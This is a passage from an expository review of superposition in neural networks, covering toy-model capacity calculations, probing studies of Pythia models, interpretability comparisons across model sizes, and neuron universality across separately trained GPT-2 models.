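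Some of the mixed neurons would be easy to mistake for dedicated ones. In one arrangement, a neuron takes in feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −½, and its outgoing weights are ½ for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. Feature 2 shifts the reading of feature 1 by only a quarter of its own value, while feature 1 shifts the reading of feature 2 by four times its own value, an error that a second neuron suppresses. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that activate the first neuron most strongly would see feature 1 almost every time.

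### Two features, one dimension

The simplest case that allows sharing has two independent features and a single dimension, with all biases set to zero. Let feature 1 be at least as important as feature 2, and let their activation probabilities be p₁ and p₂. The network can store feature 1 alone, with W = [1, 0], or store both features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1].

If the network drops feature 2, it makes an error of x₂ whenever that feature is present. The average of x² for a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is I₂p₂/3.

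If it stores both, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These are correct when at most one feature is present. When both are present, each reading is off by the smaller of the two values. For example, if x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.2, the readings are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.2. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so the loss is p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6.

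Sharing therefore wins when

p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6 < I₂p₂/3, or p₁ < 2I₂/(I₁ + I₂).

The frequency of the competing feature, p₂, cancels. The harm from dropping feature 2 and the interference from keeping it both occur only when feature 2 is present, so both are proportional to p₂.

For equally important features, the right-hand side is 1, so sharing is always better. If feature 1 is present in one input out of a hundred, it gets its own dimension only if it is at least 199 times as important as the other feature.

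This result relies on several simplifications, but they change little for sparse features. With a bias, the network could guess a dropped feature's average value instead of zero, which reduces the loss from dropping it by less than 1% at p₂ = 0.01. Allowing feature 2 to have a shorter direction than feature 1 raises the factor of 199 to about 230. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a version in which features are either on or off. In that version, dropping one of two equally important features gives a loss of p and sharing gives a loss of 2p², so sharing is better when p is below one half. With unequal importances, the factor is 99 instead of 199.

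Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, for a network without biases, in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. He found another arrangement, in which both features point in the same direction and the network stores roughly their sum. When the features are equally important, this works better than opposite directions if the features are common, with p above about 0.57.

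Independence matters more than any of these details. If the features are not independent, p₁ in the inequality becomes the probability that feature 1 is present *given that feature 2 is*. If two features always occur together, this probability is 1, and they will not share a dimension as opposites unless they are equally important. If they never occur together, it is 0, and sharing adds no error however large the gap in importance. Language has many pairs of features that rarely occur together, such as Korean text and HTTP requests. A feature with many such partners might never get its own dimension.

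### A long list of features

Elhage and colleagues left open whether making networks larger would be enough to eliminate superposition, and what that would require of feature importance and sparsity. The two-feature comparison gives a rough answer. The calculation below is simplified and does not come from a published paper. It allows only dedicated dimensions and opposite pairs, treats the features as independent with the same p, and assumes that there are always more features than the layer can hold.

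Rank the features by importance, and suppose that the top k have dedicated dimensions. The other m − k dimensions hold two features each, so the layer stores 2m − k features in total. The network would do better to make its k-th dedicated dimension a shared one if the most important feature still left out passes the test above. That feature has a rank of about 2m − k, so the boundary lies where

I(k) / I(2m − k) = 2/p − 1.

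If importance falls as 1/rank, the left side is (2m − k)/k, and the solution is k = pm. At p = 0.01, 1% of the dimensions are dedicated at every width, so the feature ranked 1,000th gets its own dimension once the layer has 100,000 dimensions.

If importance falls as 0.7 to the power of the rank, as in the 20-feature experiment, the left side depends only on the gap between the two ranks. At p = 0.01 the solution is m − k ≈ 7, so a layer with five dimensions would have no dedicated dimensions, and one with 1,000 would have about 993.

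The table gives the width at which the 1,000th feature gets its own dimension, for these two curves and three others.

| Importance falls as | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7^rank | 1,004 | 1,007 | 1,011 |
| 1/rank² | 2,700 | 7,600 | 23,000 |
| 1/rank | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1/√rank | 181,000 | 20 million | 2 billion |
| not at all | never | never | never |

The 1/rank row supports Elhage and colleagues' footnote, since every feature gets its own dimension once the layer is wide enough, yet at p = 0.01 about 99% of the dimensions are shared however wide the layer becomes. The footnote's condition that the importance curve "isn't flat" is too weak. If importance fell by half and then levelled off, no sparse feature would ever get its own dimension, because the features competing with it would never become unimportant enough. The curve has to keep falling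 towards zero, which is how Elhage and colleagues say they usually imagine it.

The bottom row is troubling because it also covers features that differ only in how often they occur. With equal importances, the test becomes p₁ < 1, which always holds. If biases are allowed, it becomes p₁ < 1 − ¾p₂, which still holds for any two sparse features. The network therefore does better by fitting one of the remaining features in beside a common feature, however rare the remaining features are.

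Frequency still affects how much room a feature gets. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, and the features formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more common, the others moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about two and a half times rarer than the rest, it disappeared, and the other four formed two opposite pairs. In their larger model, where all features were equally important and equally frequent, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored.

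It is unclear which row describes a language model. Its training loss has no importance weights, since every word of text counts the same. The closest equivalent of Iᵢ is how much a feature improves the prediction *when it is present*, and that may vary much less than frequency does. When an obscure town comes up, recognising it might help as much as recognising a famous one. If most features differ mainly in frequency, many of them may have no size threshold. Elhage and colleagues suggest estimating the importance curves of real models by training models of different sizes, but they had no such estimates.

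### Capacity as a budget

Restricting the layer to dedicated dimensions and opposite pairs is a strong assumption, since Elhage and colleagues' networks also formed triangles, pentagons and other shapes. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, avoid it by treating the layer's m dimensions as a limited resource that features share. Each feature receives a capacity between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to at most m. Shi and colleagues show, by rearranging the formula, that this capacity equals feature dimensionality.

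When the loss is as low as possible, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot reduce it. A little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a whole dimension if even the last bit of capacity reduces the loss by more than this amount, and nothing if even the first bit reduces it by less. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each extra bit of capacity helps more than the one before, the loss is lowest when each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing.

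Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network that has to compute v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … with too few neurons, each of which squares its input. The features are independent and identically distributed, and differ only in their coefficients vᵢ. The answer depends on the kurtosis k, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. For the features in their experiments, k = 1.8/p. When k is above 3, the network

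- ignores feature i if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1),
- gives it a fraction of a dimension if vᵢ lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ,
- gives it a whole dimension if vᵢ is above λ,

where λ is a constant that makes the capacities add up to m. When k is 3 or less, which means that p is at least 0.6, no feature shares. At p = 0.01, k is 180, and the upper boundary is about 90 times the lower one.

These formulas provide a check on the pairs-only calculation. Leaving out feature i increases the loss in proportion to vᵢ², so vᵢ² is the natural counterpart of importance. If vᵢ² falls as 1/rank and p is 0.01, about 1.1% of the dimensions are dedicated, compared with 1% in the pairs-only version. If vᵢ² falls as 0.7^rank, the shared features take up about five dimensions, compared with seven in the pairs-only version. The two models are rather different but give fairly similar results for how the importance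 curve sets the threshold.

The two models differ in how a feature comes to have its own dimension. In Elhage and colleagues' model, a feature's capacity stays at half a dimension over a wide range of settings, whereas in the squaring model it rises smoothly. If importance falls as 1/rank, a feature in the squaring model already has half a dimension at about a quarter of the width at which it gets a full one. The width at which a feature counts as having a dedicated dimension would then depend heavily on how strictly a researcher defines "dedicated".

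Scherlis and colleagues also retrained Elhage and colleagues' model with six features, one of which differed in importance from the other five. With three dimensions, that feature still shared a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, but with five dimensions it did not. The pairs-only calculation predicts both results. Three dimensions can hold all six features only if every dimension is shared, so giving the important feature its own dimension means losing another feature. With five dimensions, only one pair of features has to share, and that pair can be two of the less important ones.

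### Weak and strong superposition in language models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked how the loss should fall as a layer widens. They used almost the same toy model but removed the importance weights, so their features differed only in frequency. The argument above implies that no feature in such a model should get its own dimension unless something else discourages sharing.

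Weight decay can give a common feature its own dimension. Suppose the network incurs a fixed penalty for every direction it stores. The benefit of storing a second feature in the opposite direction is proportional to that feature's frequency, so if the second feature is rare enough, the penalty outweighs the benefit and the common feature keeps the dimension to itself. Liu and colleagues varied weight decay to control this effect. With moderate decay, their networks stored roughly the m most frequent features cleanly and ignored the rest, which they call *weak superposition*. With negative decay, which pushes every direction towards a length of 1, the networks stored all the features with overlaps, which they call *strong superposition*.

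Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the ignored features, so it depends on how often those occur. If frequency falls as rank to the power −1.2, the theoretical loss falls as the width m to the power −0.2, and doubling the width reduces it by only about 13%. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between feature directions. The typical squared overlap in m dimensions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. Loss exactly proportional to 1/m would give an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency curves, in networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

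The two regimes have different consequences for the limit definition. Under weak superposition, more features get their own dimensions as the layer widens, and the millionth feature gets one at about a million dimensions. Under strong superposition, widening the layer slightly reduces the interference affecting every feature, but no feature gets its own dimension until there are about as many dimensions as features.

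Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix. This matrix holds one vector per token and turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. Every token had a vector of substantial length, and the tokens far outnumbered the dimensions, so the directions had to overlap. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They also fitted the models' losses on four text collections with a term proportional to 1/m^α plus a constant for each combination of family and collection, and found a best fit of α = 0.91 ± 0.04.

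This is good evidence that output matrices are in strong superposition, but much weaker evidence about neurons. Tokens are a convenient stand-in for features, but a model presumably represents many things that are not tokens. The output matrix also reads from the residual stream, which has no neurons. The 1/m pattern does not show that training arranged the directions in any special way, because random directions have the same average squared overlap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss also depends on the network's depth, and Shi and colleagues think the mechanism behind the fit has yet to be established.

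Shrinking overlaps also don't show that features are becoming dedicated. Suppose 50,000 features are spread as evenly as possible over 5,000 dimensions. Two feature directions have a typical cosine of 0.013, so they are almost perpendicular. But each feature overlaps with 49,999 others, and the squares of those overlaps add up to 9. Adding 1 for the feature itself makes 10, and the feature's dimensionality is the reciprocal, 1/10. In general, n evenly spread features in m dimensions each have a dimensionality of m/n.

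With ten times as many features and dimensions, or 500,000 features in 50,000 dimensions, the typical cosine falls to 0.004, but the dimensionality remains 0.1. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, pairwise overlap can shrink towards zero without any feature coming closer to having its own dimension.

### Mixed neurons with room to spare

All these calculations describe the arrangement with the lowest loss, which training may not find. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own, so superposition was unnecessary. Neurons with several meanings appeared anyway, an effect they call incidental polysemanticity. In Shi and colleagues' explanation, the random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there.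 According to the summary of the mathematical result in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a constant fraction of features end up sharing neurons in this way, even when neurons outnumber features.

If each of n features lands on one of m neurons at random, any two features land on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of these collisions is about n²/(2m). With 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about 500 collisions, and about 63% of the features share a neuron with at least one other. With 10,000 neurons there are about 50 collisions, affecting nearly 10% of the features. The expected number falls below one only when the number of neurons is on the order of n², which here is a million.

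*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives the same width in a proof about sparse autoencoders. With at least n² neurons, each of n features very probably has its own neuron at the start of training, strongly aligned with that feature and no other. The proof relies on this initial alignment to show that training then makes the neuron match its feature almost perfectly.

Adding neurons still helps long before that point. The toy networks in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) had more monosemantic neurons the wider they were, although the monosemantic *fraction* was highest with one neuron per feature. The limit definition also doesn't require a network free of collisions, because it applies to one feature at a time. In the random-landing estimate, a given feature has a collision risk of about n/m. With ten neurons per feature, that risk is about 10%, which would just satisfy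 the "usually" reading if it allows a 10% failure rate.

That works only if the number of features stays fixed while the network grows. If wider networks also learn proportionally more features, n/m doesn't fall. A feature would then fail to get its own neuron in the same share of training runs at every size, unless it also occupied other neurons and one of those held no other feature.

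## Evidence from networks of different sizes

Nobody has a list of a real network's features. To test whether neurons become dedicated to individual features as networks grow, researchers have to choose some properties and look for a neuron that matches each one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this for more than 100 properties in seven language models.

### Sparse probing of the Pythia models

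The seven models belong to the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text, in the same order and for the same number of steps. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 MLP neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether the input has some property. Gurnee and colleagues limited their probes to k neurons in one layer. They began with k = 256, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained the probe on those, and repeated until one neuron was left. If one neuron predicts the property as well as 256 do, it may be dedicated to that property. If one neuron predicts it poorly but three together predict it well, the property may be in superposition. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most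 of the inputs with the property and raises few false alarms.

The properties included the language of a text, the programming language of a source file, parts of speech, capital letters, facts about people such as their occupation, and 21 compound words such as "social security".

Some neurons matched a property closely. One neuron in the model with a billion parameters fires on the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other programming languages. Other neurons fire on French text. Fixing a French neuron at zero made the model worse at predicting French and left it about the same on other text. The loss on French rose by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The large model's French neuron therefore looks dedicated to French from its activations, even though it has little effect on the model's behaviour. Perhaps other neurons in the large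 model carry much of the same information.

The compound words show why a good probe score is not enough. For each one, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its two words, but on a wider range of text these neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The model could still distinguish "social security" from other phrases, because the summed activation of three such neurons was higher for that phrase than for anything else. Another neuron scored above 0.95 for scientific paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the probe's training data to affect the score.

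### Four patterns

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the best single neuron for each property across the seven sizes. On average, larger models used fewer neurons per property, but individual properties followed four different patterns.

Some properties gained a neuron of their own as the models grew, including facts about people and some properties of whole passages. This is what the limit definition predicts. To explain it, Gurnee and colleagues suppose that networks learn features roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss. The result satisfies the "once" reading. It is consistent with the "usually" reading but doesn't confirm it, because there was only one network at each size.

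For some of the simplest text properties, the best neuron in the small models matched the property more closely than the best neuron in the large ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the large models had split the property among several neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and internet posts written in capitals for emphasis. If every larger network lacks the neuron for capitals, then "all capitals", like dog in the invented table, is a feature only under the "once" reading.

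The evidence for splitting is indirect, because the probe shows only that the best single neuron got worse, which superposition could also cause. Gurnee and colleagues proposed testing directly whether the activation of the small model's neuron can be predicted by adding up a few of the large model's, but left this for later work. They did find neurons for particular sports, which together would identify athletes even if no neuron stood for "athlete". On closer inspection, most of these responded to anything about their sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.

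A third group, including parts of speech and compound words, hardly changed with size. Such a property may have a dedicated neuron at every size, which puts its size threshold below the smallest model, or at none, in which case the threshold is above the largest model or doesn't exist. Compound words may belong to the second kind, since the neurons that scored well on them were mixed. No word can complete two compounds at once, and in the two-feature calculation, sharing a neuron has no disadvantage when two features never occur together. "Social security" might therefore never get its own neuron, which would count against the idea that every feature eventually does. A 43-fold range of neuron counts is too narrow to settle this.

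The last group appeared almost at random, with a good neuron at one size and none at the next. This counts against the "always" reading, unless the required size is above that of the largest model, but is less of a problem for "usually". Suppose a neuron forms in 90% of training runs at every size, which just meets the standard for "usually" if a 10% failure rate is allowed. The chance that seven networks all have it is 0.9⁷, or 48%. More than half of such properties would be missing from at least one network, and would look erratic in a study with one network per size.

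Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons for one property, whether a factual statement was false. Their probe's accuracy kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe was detecting something like surprise at an unexpected word. The models' activations carried information that separated true statements from false ones, but an auditor looking for a "falsehood" neuron would not have found one.

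### Whether larger networks have more interpretable neurons

If larger networks give more features their own neurons, people might find those neurons easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea on nine image models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million.

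Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units.

Participants scored about 80% on all nine models. They did no better on larger models or models trained on more data, and slightly worse on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Scores fell sharply when the images came from slightly less extreme activations, so participants had learned what a unit responds to most strongly but not how it behaves in general.

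The comparison between models is less reliable than it looked. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 scored higher in the original study, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 exceeded its baseline by more, about 26 points compared with 23.

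Colin and colleagues devised new tasks, such as clicking on the part of a new image where a feature should be active. A small vision transformer scored 80.3 and a larger one of the same type scored 86, where chance is 50. Four other models of about the larger size, with different training objectives, scored between 71 and 79.7, so the training objective made more difference than size did. These scores are for entries in sparse autoencoder dictionaries, so they aren't evidence of whether any neuron was dedicated to a feature.

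The best-known early study of language models is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2's largest version, using examples of text that activated the neuron. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, scores "plummet" as the explained model gets larger. They were already low, averaging 0.147 in one layer of GPT-2.

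These scores measure how well a neuron can be explained, so they don't show that neurons become less dedicated as networks grow. A neuron for the chemical structure in the AlphaFold example would be perfectly dedicated but would score badly, because nobody could explain it. Larger language models may have more neurons like this, each standing for one thing that is hard to describe in a short sentence.

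A high score doesn't require a dedicated neuron either, because a direction can be easy to understand even when every neuron that contributes to it responds to a mix of features. In the same layer of GPT-2, Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easy to explain and reached an average score of 0.718, almost five times the average for neurons. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) likewise found directions in an image model for which the most activating images were more alike than they were for single neurons.

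The explanations may also be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2. If a neuron stands for years, for example, changing its activation should change how the model completes "The year after 1990 is". Even the explanations with the highest scores had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations had little or no effect of this kind.

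Interpretability scores are more useful for comparing networks that differ in only one respect. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had a language model describe 100 neurons from each network and then use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. Chance is 0.5. An ordinary network scored 0.605. The sparse network, which is wider and allows only a few neurons to be active at a time, scored 0.866. An ordinary network of the same width scored 0.667, so most of the improvement came from forcing the activations to be sparse.

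### Newer evidence on selectivity

Two more recent studies measured selectivity across sizes and appear to disagree. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) picked 1,000 neurons at random from each of six Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each neuron, they found the input property that moved its activation furthest from its average, and measured how much inputs with that property stood out from the rest. These inputs stood out less as model size increased.

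The only properties tested were nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of text. A neuron dedicated to legal citations or chess notation would look unselective when tested only for these properties, and a larger model probably has more such neurons. The decline could therefore mean that neurons are becoming more mixed, or that they are specialising in properties that weren't tested.

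Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, avoided choosing properties in advance. They ran two models of similar size from different families on about ten million tokens of text and calculated how strongly each neuron's activations correlated with those of every neuron in the other model. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match. The reasoning is that neurons dedicated to the same feature will match, while neurons that mix features will usually mix different ones in different models.

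The language models had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, and between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many shared neurons, so the fraction that is shared is about a fifth as large. Image models gave similar exponents. Untrained networks had few shared neurons and showed no such trend.

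The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the selectivity of the others stayed near zero. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by comparing each neuron's output weights with the vectors for every token in the vocabulary, to see whether the neuron promoted a few tokens much more than the rest. In the larger models, shared neurons also responded more often to code and mathematics. One shared neuron in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters picked out JavaScript functions from a mixture of programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unshared neuron that also fired on JavaScript.

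This may explain Wang and colleagues' result. If shared neurons are a small fraction of the network, and that fraction shrinks as models grow, a random sample will consist mostly of unselective neurons, especially in larger models. The average neuron can then become less selective even as the number of selective neurons rises.

The pattern also resembles the footnote to the limit definition, in which more and more features get their own neurons while a large fraction stays in superposition. In the pairs-only calculation, the dedicated fraction stays constant when importance falls as a power of rank. Dravid and colleagues propose a model in which it shrinks. Let sᵣ measure how cleanly some neuron isolates the feature of rank r, and let importance fall as r^−β with β above 1. The network maximises

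Σᵣ r^−β log(1 + sᵣ), with Σᵣ sᵣ limited to a constant times N,

where N is the number of neurons. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. Balancing them across features, as in Scherlis and colleagues' capacity budget, gives

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to some rank r₀, and zero for the rest. These values add up to roughly r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The network spends much of its extra capacity on making the top features cleaner still, which leaves less for new ones.

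Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. A feature ten times further down the ranking would need between 27 and 100 times as many neurons. Every feature would appear once the network was large enough, but the size required would rise steeply down the ranking.

The exponent by itself is weak evidence for this model, because some value of β fits any exponent below 1. The rise in selectivity among shared neurons is a better test, and it matches the model's prediction. But a shared neuron isn't necessarily a dedicated one, since two networks could both have the same mixed neuron. A feature that has its own neuron in one network may also be missing from the other. Dravid and colleagues describe their selectivity measures as proxies. Their evidence suggests that larger networks have more dedicated neurons, but they don't track any particular feature from one size to the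 next.

### What changes when a network grows

Even within one family, "larger" means several things. The table gives the shape of the Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

| Parameters | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| 160 million | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| 410 million | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
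| 1.4 billion | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

From 410 million to 1 billion parameters, the layers become twice as wide, but their number falls by a third. A property that loses its neuron at this step might have split or might have needed the missing layers. Pairs of models that differ in only width or only depth are easier to interpret. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters have the same number of layers and differ in width, as do the two largest. The models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion have equally wide layers and differ in depth. But the residual stream widens along with the MLP layers throughout the family, so the pairs that differ in width change both the number of neurons and the size of the vector the neurons read from.

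The Pythia models all trained on the same data, which is a problem because developers usually give larger models more. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 24 million per neuron in the smallest model and about 570,000 in the largest, so the series approaches a different limit from the one that frontier models approach. The image models that Zimmermann and colleagues compared differed in architecture, data and training objective.

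To check whether training time could explain their trend, Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, at five sizes and several points in training. The number of shared neurons at each size changed little after about 50 billion tokens. At the end of training, 517 of the 3,072 neurons in the smallest models were shared (17%), compared with 5,178 of 98,304 in the largest (5%). This is good evidence that the trend comes from network size, although width and depth still changed together.

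Searching for the best neuron also favours large networks. If the scores of irrelevant neurons followed a normal distribution, the best of 12,288 would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 524,288 about 4.7. The best score would therefore rise somewhat with size even if no neuron became dedicated. Some measures of overlap are also biased. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a word with two meanings can activate the same neurons for both simply because the spelling is the same. By its measure, this effect is stronger in Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model than in its 1-billion-parameter model.

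The choice of properties may matter most. Gurnee and colleagues only counted properties that most people would recognise as features, so their probes would have missed any neuron dedicated to something unfamiliar. Using a fixed list also makes splitting look like failure. If a neuron for French is replaced by separate neurons for French verbs and French place names, each new neuron will do worse on a probe for French, even though the network has become more specialised.

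A cleaner test would change only the number of neurons in each MLP layer and keep depth, the residual stream, the data and training steps fixed. The learning rate and initial weights would follow maximal-update scaling, to avoid the kernel limit. Separate series of networks could vary depth and the amount of data. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) does something similar in small networks by spreading a fixed number of non-zero weights over more neurons. Features interfered less and accuracy rose, so the number of neurons matters even when the number of parameters stays the same.

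Researchers should draw the candidate properties from the networks themselves. For each neuron in a small network, they could look for its closest counterpart in the larger ones, then check whether a few neurons in a larger network add up to it, which would detect splitting directly. They would also need to search the larger networks for neurons that have no counterpart in the small ones. Every match should pass tests of weights, activations and effects on behaviour, at several cutoffs and in comparison with randomly rotated activations.

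Finally, each width needs many training runs, and even 20 would give only a rough estimate of how reliably a neuron forms. If a neuron forms in 80% of runs, there is about a 1% chance that it will appear in all 20 and about a 21% chance that it will appear in at least 18, which would meet a 10% limit on failures.

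## Evidence from separately trained networks

If large networks reliably dedicate a neuron to a feature, separately trained large networks should each have a neuron for that feature. Interpretability researchers use *universality* for the broader claim that different networks learn the same features. The usual test is to train several networks from different random weights and look for neurons that respond to the same inputs.

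### From convergent learning to universality

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers on ImageNet. All four had nearly the same architecture as AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, and differed from one another only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers paired each neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another, and calculated how strongly each pair's activations correlated across the validation images. For each neuron, they then recorded the most strongly correlated neuron in the other network.

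A "neuron" here is one detector that the network applies at every position in the image. In the first layer, the best-matched neurons had a correlation close to 1 with their partners, while the worst-matched had only about 0.3. The table gives the share of neurons in each layer that had no partner with a correlation above 0.5.

| Layer | Neurons | No partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
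| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A neuron with no match in the other network may respond to something that network never learned, or that network may spread the same information over several neurons. To find out which, Li and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of the activations of a few neurons in the other network. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, using an average of 4.7 neurons in the first and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of neurons, and the researchers did not fully understand why.

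"Convergent Learning" (Li et al., 2015) reports that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that groups of neurons in different networks often span the same small subspace along different axes. For example, one network might use six neurons to represent the variation among human faces, while another uses five. Both networks would represent faces, but their individual face neurons would not correspond, and none of those neurons would stand for a feature under the limit definition.

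Five years later, Olah and colleagues stated convergence as a general claim: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They found curve detectors and neurons that respond to fine detail beside blur in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a couple of these low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether low-level visual features were the rule or the exception. The correlations in the table give some reason to suspect they are the exception, since agreement was best in the first layer and much worse in later ones.

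### Four kinds of agreement

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels at which two networks can agree. Networks agree in *function* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and in *algorithm* if they also get there by the same steps. Two networks that sort lists without error agree in function, but they differ in algorithm if one repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining item and the other merges shorter sorted lists. Networks agree in *representation* if their activations contain similar information, and in *implementation* if individual components, such as neurons, do the same specialised job.

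The limit definition concerns dedicated neurons, so only agreement in implementation bears on it directly. Suppose one network has a neuron for cats and another for cars, while a second network has a neuron for cat+car and another for cat−car. Whether a picture contains a cat can be determined from either network's activations, so the two agree in representation. They could also label every picture identically, but only the first has a neuron dedicated to cats, so they differ in implementation.

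Much of the older evidence for universality concerns representation. In model stitching, for example, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a learned linear layer. If the combined network works well, the early layers supplied the information the later ones needed. But the linear layer can mix neurons freely, so success doesn't show that any neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other.

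### GPT-2 trained from five seeds

Gurnee and colleagues looked for implementation agreement in two sets of language models, five versions of GPT2-medium and five of GPT2-small. The models in each set were trained on the same data from different random seeds. They chose these conditions to favour agreement, so the level they found should be a rough upper bound for networks that differ in more ways.

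They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models. For each MLP neuron in one GPT2-medium network, they found the neuron with the highest correlation in each of the other four. To allow for chance matches among 98,304 candidates, they also measured a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other network by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer, and searched the resulting directions in the same way. A neuron's score is

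excess correlation = average over the other four networks of (best match among neurons − best match among rotated directions).

If neurons were no more special than other directions, the score would be around zero. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, though they acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary. They repeated the search in GPT2-small and Pythia-160M. The counts for the two smaller models in this table are calculated from the percentages.

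| Model | MLP neurons | Universal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |

The low percentages are consistent with the limit definition, which allows a large fraction of features to stay in superposition at any size. But they rule out the idea that most neurons in a medium-sized language model belong to a standard set that every training run reproduces.

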